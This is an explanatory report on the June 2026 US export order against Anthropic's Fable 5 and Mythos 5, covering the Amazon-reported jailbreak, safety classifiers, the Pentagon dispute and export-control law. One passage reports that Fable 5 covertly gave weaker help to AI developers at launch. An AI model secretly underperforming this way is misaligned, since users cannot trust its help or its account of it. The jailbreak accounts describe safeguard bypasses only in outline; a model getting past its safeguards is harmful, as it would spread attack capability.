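# The June 2026 US order restricting foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

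## What were Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and where did Anthropic stand with Washington?

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order took effect immediately and applied to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer. On June 26 the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls. Fable 5 came back on July 1. Bloomberg, in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), called the order unprecedented.

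The order was an export control, a legal restriction on sending listed goods, software or technology abroad or to foreign persons. Exporters usually have to apply for a license to make a given transfer, and the government grants or refuses it. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system for civilian technology that also has military uses. Its rules also treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as an export, so an export control can apply to a foreign engineer in an American office.

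Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it believed the government had learned of a jailbreak of Fable 5. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak gets a specific kind of blocked answer, while a universal one unblocks a wide range of harmful behavior.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

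Both models descend from one that Anthropic had declined to sell to the public. On April 7, in *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. Within a few weeks, the model had found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, in every major operating system and web browser, nearly all without human steering. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it just by connecting. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, the model chained several flaws to go from ordinary user access to complete control of the machine.

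An attacker could use the same skills, and Anthropic did not yet have safeguards that would reliably block the model's most dangerous outputs. So it gave the model to defenders first. Project Glasswing began with Anthropic and 11 other named members, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, plus more than 40 organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. It was already discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials.

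By June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. On June 2, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to the original 50 or so. Many of the new organizations were in power, water, healthcare and communications. The program was thus designed to include foreign users when the government barred them ten days later.

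Anthropic also wrote in its June 2 announcement that a general release would need highly robust safeguards that it and, to its knowledge, every other developer had "yet to develop". One week later it released Fable 5 to everyone and described its safeguards as robust enough, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier statement. The company has since said that it doubled the number of people working on the problem in the month before launch, so the work may have been close to done. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, attributed the timing to growing confidence in the guardrails. It also notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock market listing just over a week earlier.

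### One model, two sets of safeguards

Fable 5 and Mythos 5, both released on June 9, are the same underlying model, but they have different safeguards and are open to different users.

| | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could use it at launch | Anyone | Organizations that already had Mythos Preview, such as Glasswing partners |
| Cybersecurity requests | Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead | The model answers |
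| Price per million tokens (input / output) | $10 / $50 | $10 / $50 |
| Data retention | 30 days | 30 days |

Developers pay for AI use by the token, a short piece of text. The price per token was twice that of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model, and less than half that of Mythos Preview.

Anthropic screened requests to Fable 5 with separate AI systems called safety classifiers. It said in its launch announcement that they covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using one model's answers to train a competing model. When a classifier flagged a request, Opus 4.8 answered it and the user was notified. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of sessions had no such fallback, and in those sessions Fable 5 performed in effect as well as Mythos 5. The company had set the classifiers to err on the side of blocking. Most biology and chemistry requests,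 including harmless ones, went to the weaker Opus 4.8, and Penn conceded that some benign work would suffer at first.

This design explains why a jailbreak of Fable 5 could alarm a government. Only the safeguards separated Fable 5, which was on general sale, from Mythos 5, which Anthropic entrusted to a small group of vetted defenders, so a broad enough bypass would have given the public something close to Mythos 5. The two sides disputed how close the June 2026 bypass came to doing that.

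Customers had reasons to want Fable 5 quickly. The payments company Stripe told Anthropic that the model had completed a migration across a 50-million-line codebase in one day, work that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, reported that the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5 first on its overall index, four points ahead of Opus 4.8.

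The same article reported that at launch Fable 5 deliberately gave weaker help to people building advanced AI, without telling them. After sharp criticism from developers, Anthropic changed the rule so that the model refused such requests or passed them to a weaker model, with a notice in both cases.

Data retention changed, particularly for business customers. Anthropic would now keep all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, whether customers reached them directly or through another company's platform. It promised not to train models on the data and to log all staff access to it. Anthropic kept the data to catch new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests, which a classifier checking a single exchange would miss. The research firm Forrester warned in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* that safety monitoring and potential government visibility had become "adjacent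 concepts".

### The dispute with the Pentagon

When Anthropic released these models, it was in court against part of the government that would soon restrict them, in a dispute over the terms on which the military could use Claude. Anthropic had loosened its rules for national security customers but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department the administration calls the Department of War, told officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes a later court opinion, reports that Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and set a deadline of February 27, and that Anthropic refused on February 26.

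Hegseth then announced he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from its systems and its contractors' work. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Anthropic received formal notice of the designation on March 4. Bloomberg reported, in *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026), that the government normally reserves this authority for foreign adversaries and that the decision put a $200 million contract at risk.

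Amodei (2026) argued in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the label covered only work done directly under Pentagon contracts and did not affect the vast majority of customers. He also apologized for the tone of an internal post about the dispute that had leaked to the press.

The government argued that it could not trust Anthropic. Its lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told appeals judges on May 19 that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines" from the company, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Officials feared that Anthropic might alter its model to stop the military from doing something lawful. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, answered that the government can decline to buy a product it distrusts, and that Congress requires agencies to consider such milder measures first. The company also argued that the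 administration was punishing it for its public views on the use of AI.

Two courts heard these arguments because the Pentagon had used two statutes. According to its appeal brief, Anthropic challenged the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 in a federal district court in California and the designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington (Anthropic, 2026).

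In California, Judge Rita Lin sided with Anthropic on March 26. She wrote that the record strongly suggested that the stated reasons were "pretextual" and that the real motive was "unlawful retaliation" (Breaking Defense, 2026). Her preliminary injunction also halted the president's government-wide ban (CBS News, *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"*, 2026). But on April 8 the D.C. Circuit declined to pause the second designation while it considered the case. The judges did agree to move fast, because they thought Anthropic would likely suffer some irreparable harm (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026). So in early June Anthropic could not take on new defense contracts, but the wider federal ban was not in force.

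The courts have remained divided since. In August Lin ruled against the government again, finding that it had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic and had no articulable basis for expecting sabotage. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2–1. In Judge Gregory Katsas's view, the Pentagon "reasonably feared" manipulation of Claude's design (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the law as not covering a contractor that honestly and openly enforces its own restrictions (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

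Anthropic has asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026) wrote in late November that the full court would probably rehear the case, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*

### The June 2 executive order and testing before release

Relations with other parts of the administration were much better. Anthropic says that from about the second half of April it worked closely with the White House's cyber and science offices, the Treasury and the Commerce Department on the approach that became an executive order on advanced AI. Trump signed the order on June 2. The White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, after inviting leading AI executives, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026).

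The executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days for two main tasks. The first was to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities, with the National Security Agency's director deciding which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The second was to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the May draft had allowed up to 90 days, some in the industry had pushed for 14, and the final text added the Commerce Secretary to the officials the agencies had to consult.

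So developers' cooperation under the executive order was voluntary. The order's section on frontier models states that nothing in that section authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance for AI releases. But this limit applies only to that section, and a later clause preserves the powers each department already has by law, which include export controls. Anthropic launched its models a week after the order, almost two months before the voluntary framework was due.

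Government testers had nevertheless examined the new safeguards. By then, Anthropic had worked with US agencies on pre-release testing for nearly two years, including the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic says that in the weeks before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), private organizations and its own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. It did not say how many of those hours were the US government's.

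Anthropic was more specific about the British work. It wrote on June 9 that none of the testers had found a universal jailbreak, but that AISI had "made progress towards one" in a brief initial testing window. It said that preventing universal jailbreaks completely was likely impossible, and that it aimed instead to make them slow and costly enough that it could detect them before anyone used them at scale. Fable 5 was on general sale on the evening of June 10.

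## How did the order come about?

### Distrust before the launch

The administration first threatened Anthropic with export controls around the start of June, before Fable 5 went on sale. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House's reason was that officials had learned that an organization abroad with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Anthropic's Mythos model. A source close to Anthropic told Axios the case involved a global telecom company, and that Anthropic revoked its access without needing a threat.

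*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), citing The Washington Post, reports that Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 trusted organizations that were to get Mythos. Many were overseas, and the administration approved the list. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecom firm that the administration suspected of links to China. Other news accounts suggested that the firm was SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. According to the Post, the longer list and the telecom firm's presence on it damaged the security agencies' trust in Anthropic. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

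The two sides also disagree about the launch itself. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites a source close to Anthropic who said that the company had told the government several times about the planned June 9 release and that the government did not object. Anthropic later made the stronger claim that it had received explicit approval, and Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) attributes the same claim to a person close to the company. None of these reports says who gave the approval or in what form.

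Administration officials complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the June 2 executive order on advanced AI. It is unclear what duty they meant, since the order's testing framework was voluntary and did not yet exist. But Anthropic had publicly welcomed the executive order and then released Fable 5 without waiting for the framework. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* suggests that this added to officials' frustration.

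### Thursday, June 11

In the days after the launch, researchers at Amazon tested Fable 5 and found a way to get cybersecurity information that its safeguards were supposed to block. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to Herrera and Nolan.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then raised the finding on a call with White House officials on Thursday. Two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that the call was already scheduled and was about something else. The officials encouraged Jassy to take the matter to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos, largely because of the danger AI-driven attacks posed to the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day. He described the jailbreak but also stressed that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, including those from other labs.

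In this version, the warning reached Washington almost by accident. But Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's model*, writes that a Politico source, also familiar with Amazon's discussions, said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. Amazon's public statement suggests the same but does not confirm it. The company said it was "not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks" and that it does not share details. As of June 14, Nolan wrote, it was unclear whether Amazon had run the tests at the White House's request or on its own initiative.

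According to GeekWire, The Information first reported Jassy's calls, and The Wall Street Journal reported what he had told Bessent. Axios added that Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share a report on the jailbreak. These accounts all relied on unnamed sources, but Anthropic confirmed Amazon's involvement when the government lifted the controls, saying that the order had followed a report by Amazon researchers (MLex, 2026).

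### Friday, June 12

National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross responded to the warnings by calling a meeting of top White House officials. The Decoder reports the meeting without giving a time, but it probably took place on Friday morning. An official told Axios that the administration then spoke with Anthropic for hours early that day but failed to get the company to pull Fable 5.

Politico described a series of tense calls over about 24 hours. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* and NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, which both summarize Politico's report, state that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dealt with Cairncross, Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, among others. Commerce Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler and several White House aides joined parts of the discussions. Amodei argued that the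 flaw was narrow and did not amount to a full jailbreak. The officials did not accept this because they believed Amazon's findings were enough to prove a national security problem. Nolan, also citing Politico, reports that Bessent told Amodei on one call that he was making a bad decision.

Anthropic's account begins later. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave Anthropic 90 minutes, until 2:30 p.m., to take down both models because of a "national security threat", with no further details. The Decoder reports that the 90 minutes began with the formal letter, which is probably a mistake. Herrera and Nolan also place the deadline before the letter.

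Both models were still running when the deadline passed. After the government told Anthropic that it would impose export controls, Amodei and other company officials kept talking to the administration, according to Axios. They argued that the bypass was relatively simple and did not show a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems, and that other models could produce the same results.

Anthropic says it received Lutnick's letter at 5:21 p.m., and press accounts put the time within a few minutes of that. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, which required government approval before any foreign national could use either model. Anthropic had switched off both models by about 10 p.m.

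### Amazon's interests

Between 2023 and June 2026, Amazon invested $13 billion in Anthropic, and it planned to invest up to $20 billion more, according to GeekWire. Amazon booked $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains from its holding in the first quarter of 2026, Fortune (2026) reported a week before the order. Fortune (2026) later attributed more than half of Amazon's record profits for that quarter to Anthropic.

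The best figure for the size of Amazon's stake comes from the papers Anthropic filed for its stock market listing in November. They projected that Amazon would own 14.7% of the company after the listing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Amazon also holds loan notes that it can convert into shares. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) reports that converting them all would have raised its stake to 23.8%. Amazon did not disclose its percentage in June, but it valued its holding that month at $190.4 billion, according to Bishop's *Who's getting Anthropic's compute spending?* (2026). The class of stock that strategic partners mainly hold generally carries no votes, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

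Amazon also supplies Anthropic, which trains and runs its models partly on Amazon's chips and has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon's cloud business through April 2036, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Amazon resells Claude to its business customers through a service called Bedrock. It also sells AI that competes with Claude, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Anthropic's filing describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as at once its "investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors".

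Commercial sabotage is an unlikely explanation for Amazon's warning, because Amazon stood to lose as both an Anthropic shareholder and a reseller of the model if it was withdrawn. Fortune offered a charitable reading, that what Amazon's people saw in Fable 5 genuinely unnerved them. Amazon also had its own reasons to worry about cyberattacks, since it hosts the systems of many companies and public bodies.

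Herrera and Nolan found it unclear whether Jassy foresaw export controls, but thought it almost certain that he knew of the tension between Anthropic and the administration. Amazon stepped back from the negotiations after the order. An Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues were joking that the company had "snitched".

### Other companies and suspected Chinese access

Axios reports that at least five companies besides Amazon called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. GeekWire, summarizing Axios, counted Amazon among the five. Axios updated its story after publication, which may explain the difference.

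Axios did not name the other companies said to have called officials, or say what they reported. If they did call, officials heard from more than one company that something was wrong. The callers may have tested Fable 5 themselves or only repeated what they had heard about Amazon's finding, and some may have been Anthropic's competitors. Without those details, the calls help explain why officials felt pressed to act but add little to the evidence about the flaw.

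The claims about China are also hard to verify. On June 13, Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that, according to one person familiar with the matter, the administration had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Albergotti could not establish which group it was, how it had gained access or how the White House knew. Nolan instead describes the same outlet's report as saying that the White House suspected the group had already used the jailbreak that Amazon found. The two versions describe different failures, because a group with access to Mythos would not have needed to break Fable 5's safeguards.

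An Anthropic spokesperson told Albergotti that the White House never raised Chinese access in conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls. The company bars use of its products from within China. It had dealt with the South Korean telecom firm some weeks earlier, and the reports do not make clear whether that firm prompted the new suspicion.

In his letter, Lutnick wrote of a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Reuters, which saw a copy. The claim that a Chinese group had already gained access rests on an unnamed source.

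### Did Anthropic refuse to act?

Anthropic published a statement on the night of June 12. David Sacks gave the administration's version in a post on X the next day. Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI and crypto czar, still advises President Trump. People close to both sides gave reporters more details.

| | The administration's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| First contact | Officials spent hours early on Friday asking Anthropic to pull the model (Axios) | The 1 p.m. call came with no earlier sign that the government saw a national security threat (Herrera and Nolan) |
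| The demand | Fix the flaw or withdraw the model (Nolan) | Take both models down within 90 minutes (Axios) |
| The evidence | A warning from a trusted partner of both sides (Nolan) | Only "verbal evidence" from the government (Anthropic) |
| Amodei's answer | The flaw was not a serious risk, and Anthropic would not fix it (Albergotti) | The flaw was narrow, and Anthropic did not refuse to resolve it (Axios) |
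| Why the order followed | It was a last resort (Bracy) | It was a misunderstanding (Anthropic) |

Both sides agree that Amodei played down the flaw and that Anthropic left the models running until the letter came. They also agree that officials asked for a withdrawal before they ordered anything.

The accounts of the first contact conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic's source complained that the company had no warning that the government saw a national security threat. Officials may well have discussed the jailbreak with the company that morning and first called it a national security threat at 1 p.m. In that case, Anthropic had several hours to consider the flaw, but only 90 minutes after learning how seriously the government took it.

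Anthropic complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence, but by Friday night the company knew in some detail what Amazon had found. Amazon had already told it about the jailbreak, and Anthropic wrote that night that it had reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the order. It also shared Amazon's report with an outside security expert, Katie Moussouris. Anthropic still did not know whether officials had other evidence or what they thought the finding proved, and the letter did not give specific details of their concern.

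The main disagreement is over whether Anthropic refused to fix anything. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic at first declined to do anything, saying the problem was "not a real issue". In another Axios report, a source familiar with the government's thinking said the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access. The source close to Anthropic denies that the company refused to resolve the issue, but the published accounts do not say what, if anything, Amodei offered to do.

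How Anthropic could have complied depends on what officials meant by a fix. Blocking one known technique is a limited task, though 90 minutes is very little time for it. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials were insisting by that weekend on guardrails that nobody could bypass, and many AI security experts say that no such guardrails exist. If officials had already demanded that on Friday, Anthropic could have complied only by withdrawing the model. It was able to do that, since it switched off both models within five hours of receiving the letter. In that sense the administration is right that Anthropic had a choice. Anthropic answers that a narrow flaw did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would halt new releases across the industry.

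Sacks accused Anthropic of putting the consumer product ahead of safety after years of telling everyone else that safety came first. The company's public statements gave the charge some force. On June 10, Amodei had called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party" for several kinds of risk, including cybersecurity, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. In its statement on the order, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but objected to how the government had acted and asked for a statutory process that was transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts".

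Calling the order a "last resort" also needs some qualification. Officials did ask for a voluntary withdrawal first, and imposed export controls only when the talks failed on Friday. But the administration had threatened such controls about two weeks earlier, and the NSA had wanted them before any jailbreak was under discussion.

### Was it retaliation?

Many people suspected that the order was punishment for Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth encouraged the suspicion. According to The Hill's *Hegseth, White House allies intensify attacks on Anthropic* (2026), he wrote on X on June 13 that the department had kicked Anthropic out of its building "forever" three months before, and added, "Every passing day proves why that was the right move." But he posted this after the decision, and neither Bracy nor NDTV lists him among the officials on the calls. The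 officials they name worked for the White House, the Treasury and the Commerce Department, although neither list is complete.

Sacks denied any link to the Pentagon dispute and wrote that the administration valued Anthropic's technical capabilities. A White House official also told Axios that the two matters were completely unrelated. Sacks was hardly neutral, since he had accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". But Axios reports that the White House had led the effort to repair relations with Anthropic after the dispute.

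Some officials took that effort's failure personally. "They screwed us", one told Axios, adding that some in the administration had argued for giving Anthropic a chance and were now questioning that. A source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that, if nobody could make the models impossible to jailbreak, the answer might simply be a change of attitude from Anthropic. That is an odd remedy for a security flaw, and it suggests that irritation with the company affected how officials handled the problem, whatever they thought of the Pentagon dispute.

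Only Anthropic received a letter, and the government did not put similar controls on other companies' models. Anthropic said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, among others, could do what Amazon's report showed, and Jassy had told Bessent that all the frontier models were a concern. The Decoder, citing The Information, reported that the government was unlikely to extend the controls to other labs. An administration official told Axios that other models were treated differently because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set, and that any model that reached it would also have to go through the administration. This distinction is reasonable if the danger was what a wider bypass of Fable 5 might release, but much less convincing if the danger was the results Amazon actually obtained, because weaker models could produce those too.

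The quick settlement is evidence that the order was not part of a plan to ruin Anthropic. Sacks said the day after the order that the problem should be easy to resolve, and Commerce officials met Anthropic's senior technical staff on June 15. The talks reached an impasse the next day, according to Herrera and Nolan. On June 30, Anthropic announced that the department had lifted the controls, which had lasted 18 days (notice reproduced in Willison, 2026). The Pentagon, by contrast, was still defending its designation of Anthropic in court months later.

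Even a short order can serve as a warning. "Companies will not screw with the White House", one person familiar with the matter told Axios. Nolan reports that Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who served briefly in the Trump administration, could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". The evidence favors the second explanation, because the security agencies were worried about Mythos before the jailbreak and none of these reports ties the Pentagon dispute to the decision. But distrust of Anthropic probably explains why officials went from a first warning to an unprecedented order in about a day.

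## What did the order require, and did the law allow it?

The government did not release Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, but Bloomberg published a copy on June 16. Commerce had a fairly strong legal claim to control the models' weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. Commerce had a much weaker claim to control customers' use of Fable 5, which consisted of sending it requests over the internet and reading the answers. No court has decided the question, because the company that sued over the order dropped its case once access returned.

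### The license requirement

Lutnick told Anthropic that "until further notice" it needed an "individually-validated license" before exporting either model, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's report. The requirement did not formally ban foreigners from using the models, but Fable 5 had so many users that it worked as a ban unless the government granted a very broad license.

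The letter's vocabulary comes from the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the detailed rules that BIS administers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* matches its terms to sections of the EAR. Anthropic needed a license for:

- an export, which means sending or taking a model out of the United States (§ 734.13)
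- a reexport, from one foreign country to another (§ 734.14)
- an in-country transfer, within a single foreign country (§ 734.16)
- a deemed export, which means releasing a model to a foreign person inside the United States.

The law treats a deemed export as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Lutnick also covered "deemed re-exports", which are equivalent releases abroad, such as one in France to a citizen of India.

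Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that "foreign person" under the EAR covers people who are neither US citizens nor lawful permanent residents, and organizations not incorporated in the United States. Anthropic's public account used the phrase "foreign national", which would ordinarily include green-card holders, so in this respect the letter was narrower than the company's description. But Lutnick also required a license for transfers "to any destination worldwide", regardless of who received them. If using a model counts as exporting it, an American on a business trip to Paris needed a license just as a French colleague did.

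Anthropic had to apply through SNAP-R, BIS's online licensing system, and mention the letter in its application. Reuters reports that Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply. The requirement would last until BIS sent another letter changing or withdrawing it.

Lutnick explained little. The Harvard Law Review essay points out that he did not say what foreign military intelligence might use the models for. He also did not mention a jailbreak in any passage the press has quoted.

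### How an "is informed" letter works

The government usually controls a technology by putting it on a public list. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number, and exporters look up their product to see which destinations need a license. To add an entry, the government publishes a rule, often after a period for public comment.

Lutnick used a faster method, the "is informed" letter. In such a letter, BIS privately tells one company that it now needs a license for a certain export, and the requirement takes effect immediately. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that BIS has used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the chip letters covered sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to specific customers that might be involved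 in work on weapons of mass destruction. They often preceded broader public restrictions.

The method was familiar, but Just Security called the order's breadth unprecedented. A letter about chip exports covers a physical product and particular buyers in a country the government is worried about. Lutnick's letter covered every foreign person and a product that had needed no license the day before.

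He cited two legal bases. The first, § 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS send a letter requiring a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a "military-intelligence end user" or serve a "military-intelligence end use" in certain countries. The second, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), part of ECRA, authorizes interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this second power.

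The order's novelty raised a question about procedure. On June 18, four House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They read § 4817(b)(2) as requiring consultation among agencies and public notice before Commerce identifies something as an emerging technology subject to control. They asked whether Commerce had done this and, if not, what allowed it to skip the process. They also asked what facts supported the finding of a military-intelligence risk, and whether Commerce had judged other companies' models by the same standard.

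Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, answered some of this at a House hearing in July. He said the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review license applications, but Kessler said an "is informed" letter did not require their formal approval. This is a reasonable answer about § 744.22, which provides for such letters, but it does not address the lawmakers' view that Congress had set out a separate process in § 4817.

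Kessler also denied that the order was based on Amazon's warning. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of CAISI, the department's AI testing center.

### What was the export?

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes three things the government might have been trying to control, which lead to very different results: the weights, particular outputs, and any access to the running model.

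Suppose a Canadian programmer in Toronto who works for an American company pastes some code into Fable 5 and asks it to find the bug. Her request travels to a data center, presumably in the United States, where the model runs. The corrected code comes back across the border as text. She never receives a copy of the model and could not run it herself.

**Control of the weights.** On this reading the programmer needs no license, because the weights stay on the server. Rozenshtein thinks export control law fits the weights best, since they are the technology itself. A company that sent them to Toronto on a disk would plainly be exporting something. But a rule that controls only the weights hardly affects customers and falls mainly on Anthropic's foreign staff, some of whom may work with the weights directly. Rozenshtein warned that it might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the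 problem that worried the government, and that over time it would make foreign talent very difficult to recruit.

The United States had tried this kind of control before, in the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which put the weights of some advanced models on the control list under the number 4E091. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, which it said "would have stifled American innovation". The Harvard Law Review essay treats the rule as rescinded, while Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a policy of not enforcing it. Either way, Lutnick could not readily use it against Anthropic a year later. Even if he could, it would not have given him the control he wanted, because, as Mayer Brown points out, it covered weights and not models as such.

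**Control of particular outputs.** The programmer did receive Fable 5's answer. The EAR defines "technology" to include information required to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and it controls some equipment and software for cyberattacks. If Fable 5 sent her working attack code, or precise instructions for building a controlled intrusion tool, Commerce could argue that the answer itself was an export to Canada. A corrected line in a billing program would not fall under these controls.

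**Control of any access.** Under this reading, the programmer needs a license before she sends her first request, whatever it is about. Anthropic understood the order this way. Commerce evidently agreed, since its June 26 letter easing the order referred to permitting "certain trusted partners to access" Mythos 5 (Reddie 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Mayer Brown also reads the June 12 letter to mean that remote use of a model counts as a release of it.

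| What is controlled | Does the programmer need a license? | Main difficulty for Commerce |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | No | It cannot justify cutting off ordinary users |
| Particular outputs | Only if the answer is itself controlled technology | Lutnick named no outputs and no controlled items |
| Any access | Yes, for every request | BIS has long treated remote use of software as outside export controls |

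If the programmer moves to San Francisco on a work visa, her request and the answer may never leave the country. Commerce then has to rely on the deemed-export rule, which applies only when someone releases technology or source code to a foreign person. If she later gets a green card, the rule stops applying because she is no longer a foreign person.

### The case against the order

The main objection is that a user of Fable 5 does not receive any controlled technology. She does not see the model's weights, architecture or source code. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that theoretical or potential access is not a release because it does not reveal the underlying technology. The Harvard Law Review essay concludes that treating an exchange of prompts and answers as a release of the model is "a considerable stretch".

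BIS had also considered a very similar case, the remote use of software in the cloud. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it did not treat such use as an export as long as the provider did not transfer technology or source code. Mayer Brown wrote on June 30 that the industry has relied widely on these opinions and that they were still on the BIS website. An agency can change its interpretation, but Lutnick did not announce a change, and thousands of American companies sell software to foreign customers on the basis of the earlier opinions. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described the order as stretching laws on the transfer of technology to target its "mere usage".

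The rules on object code support the same conclusion. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer converts it into object code, which it can run but people can hardly follow. The EAR expressly excludes object code from the deemed-export rule. So an American company may give a foreign employee in the United States a finished program, even though a determined engineer could reconstruct some of the source code from it. Someone who only sends requests to Fable 5 gets less than that employee, because she does not receive the program at all.

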